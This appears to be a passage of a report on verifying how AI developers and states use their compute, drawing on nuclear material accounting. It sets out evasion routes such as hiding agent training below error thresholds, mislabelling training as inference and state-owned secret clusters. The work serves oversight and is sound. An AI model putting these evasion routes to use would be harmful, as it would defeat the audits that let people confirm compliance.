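The strength of the 4σ result depends just as much on the error estimates being right. If they are, chance would produce a gap this large in about one of every 75,000 honest balances. If the true errors are twice as large, the gap is only 2.1σ, and almost 2% of honest balances would show a gap that large by chance. A verifier should therefore test its methods on clusters where it already knows the answer, and use the errors it measures there to judge the gap.

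### Errors that don't average out

The square-root rule works only for independent errors. Suppose the fleet in the example is spread over 20 equal data centres, and the verifier estimates each from its electricity use with a 5% error. If the errors are independent, they mostly offset one another, and the total is wrong by about 1.1%. But if they all come from one mistaken figure for the power each chip needs, every estimate is wrong in the same direction and the total is wrong by the full 5%, however many sites the verifier meters.

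Shared errors can also affect several lines of the balance. If one wrong assumption about utilisation makes the verifier credit 5% too few hours to both research and inference, the shortfalls of 22,500 and 20,000 H100e add up to 42,500. Independent errors of those sizes would typically combine to about 30,000. A shared error sometimes partly cancels, for example when the verifier uses the same wrong H100e value for a chip in both supply and declared use. This cancellation is unreliable when the verifier estimates supply from power records and use from operations.

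The same problem makes it easy to overcount the evidence. A newspaper article, a database and an analyst's report that all start from OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure count as one piece of evidence, however closely they agree. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo and uses the chip mix and power overhead from the model for OpenAI. If the overhead is wrong, the estimates of both companies' fleets will be wrong in the same direction.

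Spending gives a more independent estimate. Epoch AI's spending model puts OpenAI's fleet at 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14–2.41 million, compared with 1.74 million from power. If the errors in the two models were fully independent, a weighted average would reduce σ from 16% to about 13% of the fleet, and the smallest reliably detectable diversion from 54% to 44%. The agreement is good evidence that Epoch AI converts power and money into chips sensibly, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI disclosed everything, because a secret cluster could be missing from both figures.

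Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. The memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or less efficient, or that the two figures may follow different accounting rules. Epoch AI also estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana had 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, and that a site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had about 200,000. Once other rented chips are included, these estimates fit a total above 1 million H100e, but they don't explain the low spending.

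Repeating the balance reduces random error but not a constant bias. A verifier might draw up the logs-and-meters balance every quarter, with errors of the same percentage size each time. If all the errors were random, averaging four quarters would halve the smallest diversion reliably caught, from 4.7% to about 2.4%. If the 1% supply error instead came from a meter that was wrong by the same amount every time, averaging four quarters would lower that threshold only to 3.7%, and no number of repetitions would lower it below 3.3%.

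A constant bias cancels out when the verifier compares one quarter with the next, so a hidden programme that began in the third quarter would appear as a jump in the residual. A programme already running at the first balance would look like part of the bias, which is why the verifier should audit the first balance most carefully.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked with balances like this for decades. The IAEA calls its residual *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

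MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − final inventory

The inspectors compare MUF with its σ and with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). The IAEA's safeguards glossary uses the term "diversion into MUF" for hiding a theft within the expected measurement error. It distinguishes this from falsifying the records to make the balance close, which better measurements of the total would not necessarily reveal.

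The expected error depends on the type of plant. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, but 4% for stored scrap and 25% for stored waste. Similarly, the compute balance has its largest percentage error in slack, where the developer has the least reason to keep good records.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not requirements. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes the group's standard as a 90–95% chance of detection with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The IAEA acknowledged that it couldn't meet this standard for a single significant quantity, and adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. At a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a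 year with a 1% measurement error, the smallest loss inspectors can reliably detect is 246 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 30 bombs.

That loss is about 3% of the plutonium passing through the plant, so the nuclear balance is somewhat more precise than the one with logs and meters in the invented example. But a significant quantity is only 0.1% of such a plant's yearly plutonium, while a whole hidden AI programme would use 3.5–8% of the example fleet. A compute verifier could therefore succeed with measurements too imprecise for a reprocessing plant. If the developer hid only a short stage of agent training on top of a declared model, however, that could take well under 1% of the fleet, and the verifier would face much the same problem as the IAEA.

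If a compute verifier loosened its goal as the IAEA did, raising the smallest gap it aims to detect to match its measurement error, every balance could pass while whole programmes went undetected.

### The discrepancy at Tokai

A discrepancy can last for years even when nobody has accused the operator of diverting anything, as happened at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. The plant opened in 1988, and plutonium powder soon began to stick inside its gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures where staff handled it. Kuperman and colleagues report that material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg by 1994.

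The operator had a system for measuring the stuck plutonium without dismantling the equipment, but its overall uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurements couldn't rule out the loss of enough for a bomb.

The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and remove the plutonium. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. This took more than two years, although the IAEA's goal for detecting the sudden loss of such material is one month.

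In January 2003, Japan reported that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at an older reprocessing plant in Tokai, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later it lowered the figure to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could have known these amounts so precisely. A compute verifier should be similarly cautious if a developer fails a balance and then says its idle time was much higher than it first declared.

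Accounting can still catch problems that other systems miss. When a pipe leaked 190 kg of dissolved plutonium at Britain's Sellafield site in 2004–05, the first sign came from the plant's accounts, not its safety detectors, several of which weren't working. But it came about eight months after the leak began.

Baker gives a more optimistic account of nuclear verification. He found no known major failures in the strongest widely used system of each kind he studied, although weaker predecessors had missed violations. This is compatible with the poor record of plutonium accounting, because inspectors also use seals, cameras, site visits and intelligence. His finding may also leave out failures that nobody has discovered.

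### Where the comparison breaks down

The IAEA distinguishes bulk material from countable items. A plant that handles powder or liquid will always have some MUF, but at a site that holds only countable items, MUF should be zero and any other figure calls for an investigation. Accelerators are countable items with serial numbers, so a chip register should balance exactly. Chip-hours are more like bulk material, because measuring how a chip spent its time always involves some error. A verifier should therefore investigate even a single missing chip, but can't investigate every missing hour.

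Missing chip-hours are harder to account for than missing plutonium. The operator at Tokai could eventually scrape out the gloveboxes and weigh the plutonium it found. An hour of computing leaves behind only records and results, so if the logs are poor, nobody can reconstruct the balance later. This is a strong reason to require automatic logging before the accounting period starts.

A developer also can't stockpile unused chip-hours. It has to keep using chips to build up a large programme, which gives the verifier repeated chances to notice. The finished model, however, is easy to copy and move, and it can't be measured by weight as plutonium can. The IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium is also fixed, whereas a compute verifier would have to keep revising its target as the compute needed for training falls.

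Closing a compute balance is weaker evidence of compliance than closing a plutonium balance, even when the percentage errors are the same. Inspectors can measure plutonium directly, without relying on its owner's account, but a compute verifier may see that a chip was busy and still not know whether it was training an agent.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats the comparison with arms control as useful for methods but not for strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent may see little reason to accept limits, or even to warn its rivals of what it is doing.

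### Responding to a gap

Statistics can determine how likely a false alarm is, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, where the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

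Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity, starting with a request for clarification. They note that studies of arms control favour a permanent commission of experts to handle such requests. In the worked example, the developer might show that new racks with 25,000 H100e spent the year in testing and that another 15,000 H100e belonged to a tenant. The residual would then fall to 20,000 H100e, just below the alarm threshold.

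The verifier should accept these explanations only with evidence, such as delivery notes and the tenant's own records. It should also apply them consistently. If new racks really take that long to test, the same delay should appear in other periods, including those where it makes the developer's balance look worse. A large negative residual also needs an explanation, because the developer may have uncounted chips or may have declared work it never did.

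If questions don't resolve the gap, the verifier can make focused checks. Suppose the usage records show that the entire original gap of 60,000 H100e is in one data centre with 100,000 H100e. If the gap is hidden work, four random checks there have at least a 95% chance of finding some of it. Reaching the same chance across the whole fleet would take 49 checks. The IAEA does something similar when it has a plant measure its entire inventory again, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues point out that the expense gives operators a reason to keep good records.

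A focused check can also use much clearer evidence than the balance provides. Kimpson's current sensor missed no hidden training with its threshold set to allow either 1% or 10% false positives, and it raises an alarm only after more than one suspicious reading. It would be useful for checking a few hundred chips in a suspicious building, but false alarms would make it hard to use on a whole fleet.

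The next step is wider access. A routine test might show the verifier only whether the developer passed. If a gap remains unresolved, the test could reveal more detail, then the developer's own staff could examine the declarations, and finally the verifier could read the code. Daley warns that each step towards more assurance may also expose strategically valuable information. The IAEA handles this with *managed access*, which lets a state shield commercial secrets as long as inspectors can answer the question that brought them there. The agency can also request a special inspection if it finds a state's explanations inadequate, but it must consult the state first.

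In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, as a precaution. This would stop a violation on the declared chips, but not one at a secret site. At $2 per H100e-hour, halting the whole example fleet would cost $48 million a day. A gap just over the 5% threshold couldn't justify a full halt, since an honest developer would exceed that threshold in one balance out of 20. It would make more sense to halt only the building where focused checks had found unexplained training, or to require a much larger gap before halting everything.

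Waiting is also risky. A quarterly balance is ready only after the quarter ends, so a hidden 90-day run could finish before the verifier asks its first question. If clarification then took two years, as the clean-out at Tokai did, the developer could have trained several more models. Daley's proposed agreement between the United States and China would therefore have both sides settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. For a compute balance, they could also set a deadline for each response, so that a developer couldn't gain time by answering slowly.

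A patient developer might instead keep every gap just below the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this, and the IAEA's practice of adding up MUF over several periods would help reveal it. Four successive gaps of 1σ, each too small to set off an alarm alone, add up to 4σ. If the errors are independent, the error in that sum is only 2σ, so the total would set off an alarm.

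## When training is recorded as inference

A balance compares amounts, so its totals can match even when the developer has put some work in the wrong category. Suppose a developer with 1,000,000 H100e declares 400,000 of them for inference. Of these, 45,000 generate rollouts for an agent that the rule forbids. Another 5,000, declared as research on a translation tool, update the agent's model. The chip count and electricity bill are right and no chip-hours are missing, so readings from better meters would still match the false declaration.

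Most of this programme sits in the inference line because it consists mainly of rollouts, and at the level of the chip that label is even correct. The work counts as training because of what the developer does with the text afterwards. Several ordinary kinds of inference are ambiguous in the same way:

| Work | Permitted purpose | When it becomes part of agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Training a permitted tool | The attempts go into updating an agent |
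| Synthetic data | Examples for a narrow model | An agent learns from the examples |
| Internal coding agents | Writing the company's software | The company trains an agent on the saved sessions |
| Evaluations | Testing a model before release | The company keeps the best attempts as training data |
| Customer traffic | Answering customers | The company trains an agent on the conversations |

The right label can also change after a job has finished. A company might run coding agents in March solely to write software, then decide in June to train a model on the saved sessions. The March log was accurate when it was written, but it would mislead an auditor who read it in July.

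### Questions for the auditor

The auditor can start by asking who requested the output. Customer requests come from outside accounts. Internal requests may come from an employee, a scheduled program or an AI agent, and agents make requests much harder to trace. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Knowing that one of them made a request doesn't help much unless the log also links that agent to the person or project that started it.

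Network records could also help distinguish training from inference by showing where the output went, even when the two jobs look the same on the chip. A reply to a customer leaves the data centre, while a training rollout goes to a program that scores it. But companies have legitimate reasons to keep output inside, such as investigating misuse, so the destination alone can't prove that a job was training.

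The most direct test is whether the output changed any model. Every new version of a model should have a declared training run and a list of the data used in it. An auditor could take digital fingerprints of the models on a random sample of servers each week and ask for the training record for any new fingerprint. They could also search declared training data for text that the company had logged as evaluations or customer replies. Neither check would find a model on a server that the auditor never sampled.

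Finally, the auditor can check whether declared inference matches demand. Customers' payments can't confirm internal inference, but the auditor could compare it with the size of the staff. The earlier estimate for Meta is about 0.54 H100s per employee, and at that rate a developer with 5,000 employees would need about 2,700. If it declared 50,000 H100s for internal coding agents, the auditor should ask to see what the agents had produced. Staff at an AI company probably use far more than Meta's did, so a high figure alone wouldn't be evidence of a violation.

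### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A company would need records designed for the purpose to answer these questions routinely. In November 2026, Lifland proposed *verified compute allocation disclosures*, regular reports of how a company divides its compute, with third-party auditors to check them. The auditors would confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company isn't using any other compute. False categories are a problem for the first check, and the supply estimates in a balance help with the second.

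Dean and Larsen set out how the reports would work. The company would log every workload in GPU-hours, with the type of chip and the time window, and add other details according to the type of work:

| Workload | User recorded | Model and data | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's account or access key | Model, tokens and, where the company keeps it, the transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
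| Internal inference | Access key | The same | Whether the output feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | The same | The workloads it monitors |

The last column is the most useful for finding false categories. A bill or job log may show who used a chip and for how long, but its links would let an auditor trace output into a later training run. In the coding agents example, this works only if the company changes the March entries in June.

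Next, the company would convert its GPU-hours into a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Internal inference that supports this work counts too. A rollout therefore counts toward the project that uses it, so a company couldn't shrink its reported capabilities research by calling the rollouts inference.

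The company would then estimate its idle compute and publish the result. Dean and Larsen give this example:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, without training on the output | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output feeding into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
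| Idle | 7% |

Adding the 2% of customer traffic that feeds into training brings capabilities work to 66%. In a second example, for a company that has agreed to slow down, capabilities work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. Such a slowdown would move a lot of compute into inference, where a false label is hard to spot. If a tenth of the customer inference in the second example were fictitious, it could hide a programme using 5% of the fleet, the top of the 2–5% range. Checks against customers' own records would become more important as the slowdown took effect.

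These categories suit a limit on capabilities research better than a ban on agents. The 64% could include training for a permitted coding tool or a forbidden agent, and the published total would be the same either way. An auditor might be able to tell them apart from the code and datasets in the log, but the disclosure would need a separate line for agent training to show the difference.

Along with the percentages, the company would publish its methods, its chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen would start by publishing this in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability for false statements. They expect executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary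 than verification, so a company could in principle send the full allocation only to its auditors.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is a projection for a proposed system, and it depends on how well the measures would work against a company trying to evade them.

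To test the 6% figure, a few employees at a cooperating company could mislabel a known amount of work, and auditors who didn't know which jobs were mislabeled would try to find them. Repeated trials would give a measured error rate, although a real cheater might use a method the employees hadn't thought of. Until such trials are run, it seems safer to treat 6% as a design goal than as the accuracy of an audit.

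Whether a 6% error is small enough depends first on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all compute, a company with a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could hide about 105,000 H100e, more than the largest hidden programme needs. Over a year, that is enough for about 13 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it is 6% of the reported capabilities work, and the company has cut that work to 20% of its compute, the error is about 21,000 H100e. That is less than the smallest programme in the 2–5% range, but it could still be enough for agent training on top of a declared model.

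How much a hidden workload matters also depends on the rule. Suppose a company promises to cut capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%, but hides capabilities work that uses another 6%. The true share is 26%, so the company has broken its promise, but capabilities work has still fallen by about 60% and most of the promised slowdown has happened. Under a ban on agent training, an error of the same size could conceal a complete secret programme at a company that appears to comply fully.

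An error of six percentage points would also make the figures for small categories nearly meaningless. In Dean and Larsen's first example, non-capabilities research takes only 4% of compute, so the disclosure couldn't reliably show that the company had done any of it.

### Anthropic's published allocation

Anthropic released some figures of this kind two months before Dean and Larsen's proposal. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

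The compute figures cover 13–20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, a figure unrelated to the 6% error. Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute used for AI-driven research, while 박 describes it as safety's share within AI-led research. An auditor would look for quite different things in the logs under each reading, because only the first gives the share of research compute that AI-led work used.

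Neither figure covers the whole fleet. If research took two-thirds of all compute that July week, which would fit the first-half split that Downing reports, safety work took about 4% of the total. The proportions are almost the same in Dean and Larsen's example, where research takes 68% of compute, including 4 percentage points for non-capabilities work. Their example therefore looks realistic, but a verifier looking for hidden agent training would need to know what the other 94% of Anthropic's research compute was used for.

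One week is also a very small sample, and a company that chooses which week to publish could choose a flattering one. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down, so a verifier would want regular figures from before any such coordination to compare with later ones.

박 says that to check the allocation, outsiders would need the category definitions and a chance to rerun the company's classifier on a random sample of the data. Rerunning the classifier wouldn't take much work. If an outsider drew 1,000 workloads at random in proportion to their compute, and 6% were safety work, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. But the classifier uses the company's own records, so a false entry could produce the same wrong label in the rerun.

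Anthropic says it will embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access to its processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics, including the compute allocation. Unlike an auditor who has only a table of percentages, an evaluator inside the company could ask a researcher why an "evaluation" ran for three weeks and read the code that handled its output.

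Dario Amodei compared these evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, giving METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as his example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic could also withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Using several organisations may reduce the problems of staffing and social ties, but it wouldn't stop a company from dismissing them. If other companies or countries rely on a disclosure, the evaluators' access would probably have to come from a law or a binding agreement.

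### Checks that don't rely on the log

Engineers are working on ways to check a workload without trusting the developer's description of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables would produce evidence of the traffic, and the developer couldn't change that evidence later. The developer would keep the traffic itself. The verifier would later pick a random sample, which the developer would have to enter into a secure environment that both sides accept. That environment would output only a report in a format agreed in advance.

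Much of the security comes from repeating calculations and comparing the results, and from physical monitoring. *Zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could replace the repeated calculations if they become practical. Both sides would need to trust only some simple analogue parts, which both can inspect.

Repeating the calculation isn't enough to detect training recorded as inference. A rollout is real inference, so it would produce the same tokens the second time and pass. But the traffic record could show that the tokens went to a scoring program and that a changed model came back. The report from the secure environment would therefore have to cover where the output went as well as where it came from.

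Another approach is to limit how much of a server's output the declared work can't explain. If a server only answers customers, a verifier with the same model and inputs should be able to reproduce nearly everything it sends. Rounding can cause small differences, which a dishonest operator might use to hide other data. For example, suppose a hypothetical group of servers sends out 1 TB a day and a hidden model takes up 100 GB. If 1% of the output could carry other data, the operator could send out the whole model in ten days. At 0.01%, it would take almost three years.

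*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three thresholds, including that lower figure, and its writer would need at least one to be met before being confident that checking inference would substantially slow training. The other two are wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and having the chips prove that known work takes up more than 95% of their computation or memory. The writer knew of no prototype that met any of the three.

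This approach also suits customer servers better than training clusters, because chips that train a permitted tool constantly exchange data that serving customers would not require. A developer could keep its customer servers physically separate, so that the verifier could apply the strict limit there and examine the code and data on the training cluster. However, the developer could then no longer lend customer servers to its researchers at night.

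Interest in these methods is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs, physical sensors and related techniques. For now, though, a verifier auditing a large developer would have to work mainly from logs, interviews and commercial records.

### Privacy, secrecy and disputed categories

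Logging every workload could expose what customers type. Some customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their text, so Dean and Larsen's log would contain no transcripts for them. An auditor could still see the account, the model and the number of tokens, and the customer could confirm that number without revealing any text. These customers would be harder to include in the network scheme, because the developer has to keep the traffic until the verifier has chosen its samples. A regulator would have to either exempt them, which would leave a gap, or require the developer to keep their data sealed for a short time.

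Companies also have reasons to keep their allocation secret, since competitors could infer what is coming from a sudden rise in one kind of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies could share sensitive metrics only with governments or third-party auditors. This works well for the detailed log but less well for the totals, because the public would have to take the auditor's word that a company had slowed down.

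The boundary between categories is a harder problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't evade by redescribing their projects. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both conditions. They prefer to exempt some work so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and outside customers, but they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI development. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if those proved too hard to judge.

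Under a limit on capabilities compute, such mistakes use up some of a company's allowance. Under a ban on agents, the same preference could stop a company from training a permitted tool because it looked too much like an agent. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible when the aim is to slow AI progress overall, but the smallest hidden stage of agent training estimated earlier would use only 0.02% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's.

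All of this depends on the developer writing honest logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists partial remedies besides ordinary audits: audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what it did, and protection for whistleblowers. An audit trail can stop a company from changing an entry later, but the entry may have been false from the start. Hardware can confirm that a chip ran a certain program, but not why anyone wanted the result.

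Employees are more likely to know what the chips are used for. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives might lie in a disclosure, and that a group inside the company might deceive its leaders. Either would be risky if many researchers knew the chips' real use and could safely report it. This protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the research. 박 reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, though none of that work was fully autonomous. If agents come to run most experiments, a few people could run a mislabelled programme with hardly any colleagues able to notice.

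## State-owned and military compute

The checks described so far work because companies answer to outsiders such as investors, customers or a regulator. A ministry that owns its chips may not answer to anyone who would share its records. If a rule against agent training didn't cover those chips, a government could train the forbidden agent in a military data centre even while every company in the country accurately accounted for its compute.

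| Commercial record | What it loses when the owner is a state | What may replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | A ministry has no shareholders, and parts of its budget may be secret | Published budgets and tenders |
| Price of a chip | A state supplier can charge whatever the government likes | Output of the chip factories |
| Revenue from inference | Soldiers and officials don't pay by the token | Usage statistics, if any exist |
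| Electricity bill | A state utility may give discounts or withhold its data | Cooling equipment and generators seen from above |
| Chip maker's sales records | Buyer and seller may report to the same government | Supplies of memory and other parts |
| Signed declaration | Secrecy law may forbid the staff to make one | A statement by the government itself |

Matching invoices with payments is useful because two separate companies would have to agree to lie for false records to match. But if a state chip maker supplies a state data centre on a state grid, one government can order all three to give matching false figures.

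The loss of the declaration may matter even more. An engineer with a security clearance who described a classified cluster to a foreign inspector could go to prison. Only the government could authorise the statement, and in an international agreement the government is the suspected party. Whistleblowers would also risk prison, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work even in general, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

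### China's state fleets

Some state-controlled Chinese companies publish accounts. The three big telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are listed in Hong Kong, so a verifier can estimate their chip purchases from reported capital spending, with the usual errors. A local government's data centre has no stock-market investors to report to, so its public tenders may be the best paper record. A tender can give the number of servers, the chip model and the delivery date, but it only shows an intention to buy, so the verifier would still need proof of delivery. Where a local government subsidises power, the verifier should ask for kilowatt-hours, because a discount of unknown size makes the bill in yuan a poor guide to energy use.

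Reconciliation has to cover many sites. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes East Data, West Computing, a state project to expand China's computing capacity. In 2023, a year into the project, China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large or very large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres.

National totals are available but hard to use because they differ widely. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites figures released at a Chinese industry conference that put the country's capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, measured in 16-bit operations. An EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, so this is about 800,000 H100e. The research firm IDC projected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of that year, or just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, which would be roughly 2 million H100e at the same date. Chips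 waiting for installation and different definitions could explain much of the gap, but the gap is more than ten times the size of the largest hidden programme in the 2–5% range.

Private Chinese developers can be almost as hard to track. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relies on unnamed sources to report a planned purchase that a listed American company would probably have to discuss with investors. The chips are Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which Epoch AI's figures imply is about half as fast as an H100. The cluster would therefore have nearly 80,000 H100e, close to the top of the range for a hidden programme.

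### What satellites found at Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei says its employees own the company, so this isn't strictly a state site, but the researchers worked without most of the records that a state would withhold. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains their method.

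The researchers began with the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so the researchers excluded that zone. Four finished buildings remained, with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

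Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Three buildings were operating. For the fourth, *Huawei Horinger* uses a local government notice that the builders completed an acceptance filing around 23 September, and allows three more months to install servers.

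Cooling shows how much equipment a building could hold, so Epoch AI multiplied the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, to get 170 MW for the three working buildings. Cottier and Bye then estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, assuming that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling four months earlier.

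Together these come to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. It seems safe to conclude that Horinger is far smaller, because even the top of the interval is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

The same estimate would be of little use for finding hidden work. Its interval is 105,000 H100e wide, so a verifier relying on it alone couldn't reliably tell if the whole campus were running undeclared work. The central estimate also depends heavily on the reported figure for how full the racks are, and would rise by about 26,000 H100e if every rack were full.

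Sales figures provide only a partial check, because the chip mix at Horinger came from the same data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the campus had used about 11% of them by August, which is plausible. The other 800,000 or so chips, equal to more than 600,000 H100e, are elsewhere. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so many of the remaining chips are probably at smaller sites that are harder to assess.

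The high power use of Huawei's chips helps a verifier. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, almost twice the average for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A programme of 35,000–87,000 H100e on these chips would draw roughly 73–183 MW and need cooling to match, which makes a single secret site easier to spot.

### American budgets and classified clouds

The United States publishes far more about its military computing, but mostly about what it hopes to buy. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in the 2027 financial year. The department (the Pentagon) wants to replace scattered clusters with government-owned infrastructure, regional computing centres and containers that units can take into the field.

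If the Pentagon spent 65–75% of this on servers, as Alphabet and Microsoft do, and paid $12,000–23,000 per H100e, it would get 1.3–2.9 million H100e. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was in that range. The calculation borrows commercial ratios for an unusual buyer, and the money may never arrive. The request depends on a special spending bill that senior Republican appropriators doubted would pass, according to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. (Lackey's company sells planning software to the military and would like Congress to fund such software.)

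DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan to fund data centres secure enough for highly classified work and the first GPUs to go in them. The plan may overlap with the $46.0 billion, so a verifier shouldn't add the two figures.

This method stops working for a smaller line in the same budget. The Pentagon requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and says only that details are available at a higher classification. On the same assumptions, that sum would buy 68,000–150,000 H100e, enough for most hidden programmes in the 2–5% range, but the Pentagon might spend none of it on accelerators.

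Much classified computing runs on privately owned machines. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of new capacity for government customers, with construction starting in 2026. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, this would be about 1.2 million H100e. The announcement gives no breakdown of the capacity between Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. A hidden programme would need 3–7% of the total. Amazon also offers these customers tools for training models, so a verifier can't assume that the classified regions only run inference.

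National laboratories can disclose a supercomputer's size while keeping its work secret. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, has about 44,000 accelerators, each with roughly the peak speed of an H100, and is used mainly for classified work on nuclear weapons.

Usage statistics can sometimes take the place of revenue. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that more than 1.3 million people had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, generating "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If, for illustration, there were 50 million prompts and each used 100,000 tokens, serving them would take fewer than 800 H100s at the rate in the earlier token example. A ministry that declared 50,000 H100e for such a service would need to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that its agents work for hours on a single prompt.

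These public sources may not last. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were already asking the Pentagon to publish more about its renamed AI office, as the office's predecessor had done.

### A private developer with a classified line

Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, have agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, though Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some were still settling the details. Any of them might one day give an auditor compute accounts that list some workloads as "classified".

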